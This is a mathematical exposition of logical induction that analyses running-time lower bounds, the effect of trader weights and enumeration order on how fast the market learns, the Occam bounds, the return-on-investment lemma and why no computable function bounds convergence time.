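Let $f(t)$ be the traders' time limit on day $t$, and let $l(t)$ be the number of bits in each world. The oracle must be able to answer questions about programs that run for up to the order of

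$$l(t)^3 + t^3\,l(t)^2 + l(t)\,f(t) + f(t)\log f(t)$$

steps. If traders have $t^2$ steps and worlds have $2t$ bits, the largest term is $4t^5$, so the limit is polynomial. *Oracle Induction Proofs* traces the running time of each part of the algorithm. The largest term here comes from the budget check, which adds up a trader's results from all previous days as exact fractions. The fractions get longer with each addition, so the later additions take more time.

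The rest of the work is polynomial when the oracle handles satisfiability and consistent prices. This is limited evidence that those two tasks account for most of a logical inductor's running time, because the oracle also averages over all the traders' programs. With a limit of $t^2$ steps, there are $2^{100}$ possible strings of code on day 10, and the algorithm never has to run them one by one. The auction is therefore better evidence that enumerating the traders adds little to the running time.

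The bound also doesn't measure how long the oracle would take to answer. A real device that answered such questions in polynomial time would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

### Why the market must be slower than its traders

A logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time, even with a perfect method for checking worlds and finding prices. To prove this, suppose a program could calculate any price $P_n(\varphi)$ in time polynomial in $n$ and the length of $\varphi$. For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be the paradoxical sentence from earlier, "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents".

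A trader can run the market's program to calculate the price $p$ of $\chi_n$ before writing its strategy. If $p$ is below 50 cents, it buys one share, and otherwise it sells one. The continuity rule allows this because the trader makes the comparison beforehand, so its formula is just a fixed number of shares.

The trader gains at least 50 cents on every trade. For example, if the price is 40 cents, $\chi_n$ is true, so buying a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 70 cents, $\chi_n$ is false, so selling a share gains 70 cents.

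The trader must also limit its possible losses, because the deductive process may take a long time to settle each sentence. It therefore never has more than one unsettled bet. On day $n$ it spends $n$ steps running the process and checking whether its last bet has been settled. If so, it makes a new bet; otherwise, it waits. An unsettled bet can lose at most 50 cents, since the trader buys only below 50 cents and sells only at 50 cents or more.

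A finite calculation determines whether $\chi_n$ is true, so arithmetic can settle it, and the deductive process eventually does. The trader therefore makes infinitely many bets. It is never down by more than 50 cents in any plausible world, its gains are unbounded, and it runs in polynomial time, so it exploits the market. This means that no polynomial-time market is a logical inductor.

One of the theorems in *Logical Induction* gives a shorter proof. By this theorem, if an efficient program can list a series of theorems, one for each day, their prices on those days must tend to 1 dollar. If the market ran in polynomial time, an efficient program could list whichever of $\chi_n$ and "not $\chi_n$" is true. If $\chi_n$ were true on infinitely many days, its price on those days would have to approach 1 dollar while staying below 50 cents. If it were false from some day on, its price would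 have to approach zero while staying at 50 cents or more.

In a real logical inductor, the trader doesn't have time to calculate the price in advance. Its formula has to include the price as a variable, and its order can change only gradually as the price passes 50 cents.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar argument to show that their agent can't be as fast as the hypotheses it covers. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1 whenever the agent expected less. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never choose the recommended option.

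Without time limits, too, whichever of the trader and the market can calculate the other's next move has the advantage. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) proves that for every trading program that always gives an exact order, some computable series of prices makes all its trades lose money. In one example, a trader holds one share on the first day, bets against one share on the second and does nothing on the third. The prices go from 100 to 90, 99 and 108.9, so the trader loses 19. Svozil also shows that if a computable series of prices changes every day, a trader with the program for it can profit every day. In the example, that trader would bet against one share on the first day and hold one on the next two, gaining 28.9.

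The lower bound does not depend on the polynomial limit. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, looking at an ordinary logical inductor only on days $2^{2^n}$ gives one that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. Day 4 of the new market, for example, is day 65,536 of the original. A trader that may take $2^{n^2}$ steps has 65,536 steps on day 4, only one for each day of the original market. But the new market also takes longer per day, and an exponential-time trader that could calculate its prices would exploit it with the same kind of bet.

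The lower bound shows that a logical inductor needs more than polynomial time, but it doesn't exclude a running time such as $n^{\log\log n}$, which is barely above polynomial. The known algorithm takes exponential time or longer, which leaves a large gap between the two. The satisfiability argument doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to Budgeter's exact check, and a different algorithm might limit traders' losses in another way.

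## What enumeration does to the speed of learning

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but arithmetic cannot prove this in general. It can still prove each case separately, by running the program on that input. An efficient program can list these cases, so a logical inductor's price for case $n$ on day $n$ must tend to 1 dollar, even if the deductive process needs far longer than $n$ days to prove that case. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning "in a timely manner". For every error $\varepsilon$ there is a day $N$ after which the price of case $n$ on day $n$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of 1 dollar. But the definition puts no limit on $N$, so the learning can begin extremely late.

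Some of this delay comes from merging every trader on an endless list. Some of it would remain with any list.

### Late starts

If traders are listed in order of program length, a trader whose program and clock take $L$ bits starts on about day $2^L$. Until then, the market may misprice the trader's pattern every day, unless another trader also profits from it.

A faster timetable would shorten the wait. If the market runs every program of up to $n$ bits on day $n$, an 80-bit program starts on day 80 instead of about day $10^{24}$. Day 80 then takes far longer to compute, because the market has to run about $2.4\times10^{24}$ programs. But the total number of program runs by the time the 80-bit program starts falls from about $7\times10^{47}$ to about $5\times10^{24}$, because the original timetable reruns its early programs on each of those $10^{24}$ days.

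The faster timetable also brings in more sentences each day, and the time needed for the price search can grow exponentially with the number of sentences. A delay in days is therefore a poor measure of computing time.

### Small weights

Once a trader has started, the cap on its profit limits how often the market can repeat a mistake. The copy of trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars is always worth less than $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. Suppose a trader buys one share of a theorem whenever the price is 90 cents or less, and the deductive process proves the theorem before the next purchase. The trader gains at least 10 cents each time and never risks more than 90 cents, so a budget of 1 dollar is enough. If the trader is at position $k=10$, the cap is 6,144 dollars, so the market makes this mistake fewer than 61,440 times.

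These figures depend heavily on the weights. If we replace the factor $2^{-k}$ with $1/(k(k+1))$, the factors still add up to 1 and the supertrader still risks at most 2 dollars, but the cap becomes $3\cdot k(k+1)\cdot2^b$ dollars.

| Position | Cap with $2^{-k}$ (dollars) | Limit on mistakes | Cap with $1/(k(k+1))$ (dollars) | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 240 | 36 | 360 |
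| 10 | 6,144 | 61,440 | 660 | 6,600 |
| 20 | 6,291,456 | about 63 million | 2,520 | 25,200 |
| 100 | about $7.6\times10^{30}$ | about $7.6\times10^{31}$ | 60,600 | 606,000 |

All of these figures are worst-case limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not publish them. The last row suggests that the choice of weights does more harm than the list itself. Only traders 2, 3 and 4 have less weight under the second rule.

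The difference is even larger when measured by program length. A 20-bit program is at position 1,048,576 or later. With the original weights, its cap has more than 315,000 digits. At that position, the second rule gives a cap of about 6.6 trillion dollars.

No choice of weights can make the cap small for every long program. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, and their weights add up to at most 1, so their average weight is at most $2^{-L}$.

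### Whether the list can correct its own weights

Hutter defended the search method SIMPLE by pointing out that its list includes a better method. The same defence would work for the supertrader if some trader on its list mixed all the others with better weights.

Such a mixer exists for traders that share a time limit. If the limit is $n^3+3$ steps, the mixer can run the first $n$ of these traders on day $n$ in at most $n(n^3+3)$ steps, so it is efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues use these mixers in several proofs. They call a sequence of traders "efficiently emulatable" if a program can quickly write out the traders' programs, one polynomial bounds all their running times, and trader $k$ never trades before day $k$.

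Suppose a mixer is at position 1,000 and makes no trades before day 1,000. It combines traders that each risk at most 1 dollar, giving trader $j$ in its own list a weight of $1/(j(j+1))$. If trader $j$ is worth $V_j$ dollars, the mixer is worth at least $V_j/(j(j+1))-1$ dollars. The mixer's own cap is $3\cdot2^{1001}$ dollars, so

$$V_j < j(j+1)\,\big(3\cdot2^{1001}+1\big).$$

For trader 1,000,000, this gives a cap of about $6\times10^{313}$ dollars. Without the mixer, the cap would have about 301,000 digits. The new cap is far smaller but still useless in practice.

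The defence also covers less than Hutter's does. No single polynomial bounds the running time of every efficient trader, so each larger exponent needs another mixer. Only finitely many mixers can come before any given position on the list, so their constants grow without limit and no single constant works for all traders.

A mixer has to run in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do Budgeter's exact budget check that quickly. The mixer must therefore either use traders that limit their own losses or impose a cruder limit on losses.

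### Sentences that arithmetic never settles

Weights also affect the prices of sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Suppose trader 10 buys one share of such a sentence every day, and the price stays below 1/6,145 of a dollar. After 6,145 purchases, the trader has spent less than 1 dollar and is worth more than 6,144 dollars in worlds where the sentence is true. That would exceed its cap, so the price cannot stay that low. For trader 100, the same calculation shows only that the price cannot stay below about $1.3\times10^{-31}$ dollars.

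Garrabrant and colleagues prove a better minimum, which they call the Occam bounds. Let $\kappa(\varphi)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a language where no program's code is the beginning of another's. For some positive constant $C$, every sentence that arithmetic cannot refute satisfies

$$P_\infty(\varphi) \ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)},$$

where $P_\infty$ is the limiting price. If arithmetic cannot prove φ, the limiting price is at most $1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$.

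The proof uses a sequence of mixers. Mixer $k$ buys at most $k+1$ shares of each sentence $\varphi$, and only when the price is below $2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}/(k+1)$. It therefore spends at most $2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$ dollars on $\varphi$, and at most 1 dollar across all sentences. No program can calculate $\kappa(\varphi)$ for every $\varphi$, but the mixer can use an estimate of $2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$ that rises towards the true value as more programs finish.

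If no constant $C$ worked, every mixer would be able to buy all $k+1$ shares of some sufficiently cheap, irrefutable sentence and would end up at least $k$ dollars ahead in some plausible world. A weighted sum of the mixers would therefore exploit the market, as in the earlier proof about Solomonoff's mixture.

Here a listed mixer does correct the weights. A sentence's minimum price depends on the length of the sentence's description, and no longer on the position of a trader that specializes in it. But the theorem gives no value for $C$, and it covers only the limiting price, so it doesn't limit how long the market takes to reach that price.

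### Reinvesting profits

The trader in the table buys one share at a time, but a trader that raises its stakes reaches its cap much sooner. Suppose it starts with 1 dollar and spends half its money each round on shares that cost 83⅓ cents. The first 50 cents buys 0.6 shares. If the deductive process proves the sentence before the next round, the shares are worth 60 cents in every plausible world, and the trader's money has grown by 10%.

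At position 100, this trader reaches the cap of $7.6\times10^{30}$ dollars in about 746 rounds and the cap of 60,600 dollars in about 116. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the cap, much as Hedge's regret depends on the logarithm of an expert's weight. These counts are also worst-case.

The rule for raising stakes makes a trader's program longer. If it adds 10 bits, a trader at position 100 moves to about position 102,400. With weights of $2^{-k}$, each place down the list adds about 7.3 rounds, so the trader needs about 745,000 rounds. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, it needs only about 261 rounds, and most of the delay comes from waiting for its start day, 102,400.

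### Late and missing proofs

Rapid growth requires each bet to pay out before the trader makes the next one. Suppose every proof arrives 100 days after the purchase. A trader that buys one share a day at 90 cents then has up to 90 dollars at risk, and its copy with a budget of 91 dollars has $2^{90}$ times less weight than its copy with a budget of 1 dollar. The trader would do better to buy a hundredth of a share each day, which needs a budget of only 1 dollar but earns a hundredth as much. If it reinvests its profits instead, each round has to wait 100 days for a proof, so 116 rounds take 11,600 days.

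Delays that keep growing slow learning far more. Suppose the deductive process proves case $n$ on day $2^n$, and a trader always puts its available money into the newest case. It buys case 1 on day 1 and collects on day 2, then buys case 2 and collects on day 4. It buys case 4 next and collects on day 16, then buys case 16 and collects on day 65,536. Its fifth bet pays on day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. Other traders might do better, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose the traders in their proof for simplicity rather than speed.

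If a sentence is never proved, a trader that buys shares in it never collects a payout. With a budget of 1 dollar and a price of 90 cents, the trader can buy at most 1.11 shares and gain at most 11 cents, even in the best plausible world. The price of an unsettled sentence can therefore stay at 90 cents forever.

### Using the same dollar again

Garrabrant and colleagues handle late payments with their return-on-investment lemma. A trader has a return of $\varepsilon$ if, in every world that agrees with all the theorems, its final value is at least $\varepsilon$ times the total number of shares it trades. The lemma applies to an efficiently emulatable series of traders that all have the same positive return. It also requires that an efficient program can write a formula that gives $\alpha_k$, the total number of shares that trader $k$ trades, from the market's prices. Under these conditions,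 $\alpha_k$ tends to zero, so the market cannot keep offering guaranteed profits of a fixed size.

The proof builds one trader that copies the whole series with a single dollar. It first scales the traders down so that no $\alpha_k$ exceeds 1, and it counts every share as a full dollar at risk. It then multiplies trader $k$'s trades by

$$\beta_k = 1-\sum_{\substack{i<k\\ i\text{ still open}}}\beta_i\,\alpha_i,$$

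which is the part of the dollar that earlier trades have not tied up.

Trader $i$ stays open until the combined trader has verified that trader $i$ has made all but a fraction $\varepsilon/3$ of its trades and that its holdings are worth at least $\tfrac23\varepsilon\alpha_i$ dollars in every plausible world. The remaining trades can then lose at most $\tfrac13\varepsilon\alpha_i$ dollars, so trader $i$ is guaranteed a profit of at least $\tfrac13\varepsilon\alpha_i$ dollars before scaling by $\beta_i$.

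For example, suppose each trader buys half a share, and the first trader's bet matures just before the fourth trader starts.

| Trader | Dollars already at risk | Scale $\beta_k$ | Shares the combined trader buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |

The combined trader never has more than 1 dollar at risk. Every position eventually matures, so if infinitely many traders in the series bought half a share, their safe profits would add up to infinity and the combined trader would exploit the market, which is impossible.

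This method reuses the original dollar but does not reinvest the profits, since $\beta_k$ never exceeds 1. Its gains therefore add up instead of multiplying, which is enough for the criterion.

Checking whether a position has matured can also take far longer than the proof. The combined trader must recalculate the market's past prices and go through the plausible worlds, but it has only polynomial time each day. If a check took $2^{1000}$ steps and the trader spent $n$ steps on it on day $n$, the money would stay tied up until about day $10^{301}$.

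A position can also mature without any proof. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 70, it keeps 30 cents in every world. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to show that the market cannot keep underpricing sentences whose prices will later rise. Suppose an efficient program lists one sentence a day, and each sentence's price eventually reaches at least 70 cents. Then, for any positive margin, however small, the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ is more than that margin below 70 cents on only finitely many days.

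### Why no program can calculate the wait

Better weights and faster timetables cannot remove every delay. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a time by which a logical inductor will believe it.

If such a function $f$ existed, the price of every provable sentence φ would be above $1-\varepsilon$ on every day after $f(\varphi,\varepsilon)$. We could then run two searches side by side for any sentence φ.

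1. Go through all proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
2. Look for whole numbers $b$ and $n$ such that $n > f(\varphi,1/b)$ and $P_n(\varphi)\le 1-1/b$.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds, and $f$ guarantees that the second cannot. If φ is not provable, the first search fails. By the Occam bounds, the limiting price of φ is then below 1 dollar, so for some $b$ the price stays below $1-1/b$ from some day on, and the second search succeeds. The two searches together would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

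The difficulty is in pricing theorems high while keeping the prices of all other sentences lower. A market that priced every sentence at 1 dollar would have the right price for each theorem on day 1, but it would also give that price to every falsehood.

The same argument rules out a computable limit on the number of days on which a theorem's price is too low. If we had such a limit, we could conclude that a sentence is not provable once its price had been too low on more days than the limit allows. This is consistent with the caps on profits, because a trader that buys a theorem is guaranteed its gains only once the deductive process outputs the theorem, and no program can calculate that day in advance for every sentence.

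The speed of learning can be more predictable when a reasoner learns from observations. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) studies a reasoner who estimates a quantity from repeated experiments and updates by the rules of probability. The paper identifies conditions under which a program can calculate how long the estimates take to come within any given distance of the truth.

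Mercier and colleagues argue that scientists trust long-run statistical results only when the rate of convergence is reasonable. They consider a probability useless in practice if a program can compute it only in the limit. This objection applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices. The caps on traders' profits hold every day, but they don't limit the error in any particular price.

### A faster market inside a slower one

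The number of days a market needs also depends on which days we count. Days $2^{2^n}$ of a logical inductor form a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit. To prove this, suppose such a trader exploits the new market, using at most $c\,2^{n^c}$ steps on day $n$. Then a trader in the original market can make the same trades on days $2^{2^n}$ and do nothing on other days. Since $2^n$ eventually exceeds $n^c$, the number of steps is eventually at most $c\,2^{2^n}$, which is $c$ times the original day number. The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which is impossible.

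On this calendar, an 80-bit program that would start trading on about day $10^{24}$ of the original market is already trading on day 7, because day 7 of the new market is day $2^{128}$ (about $3.4\times10^{38}$) of the original. This almost eliminates the delay in days, but computing day 7 requires all the work of the original market up to day $2^{128}$.

The converse fails. A market can resist exponential-time traders on days $2^{2^n}$ while its prices on the days between never settle down.

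The new market is a logical inductor, because polynomial-time traders cannot exploit a market that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. There is therefore no computable limit on how long it takes to assign a theorem high probability, even though it skips almost every day of the original market.
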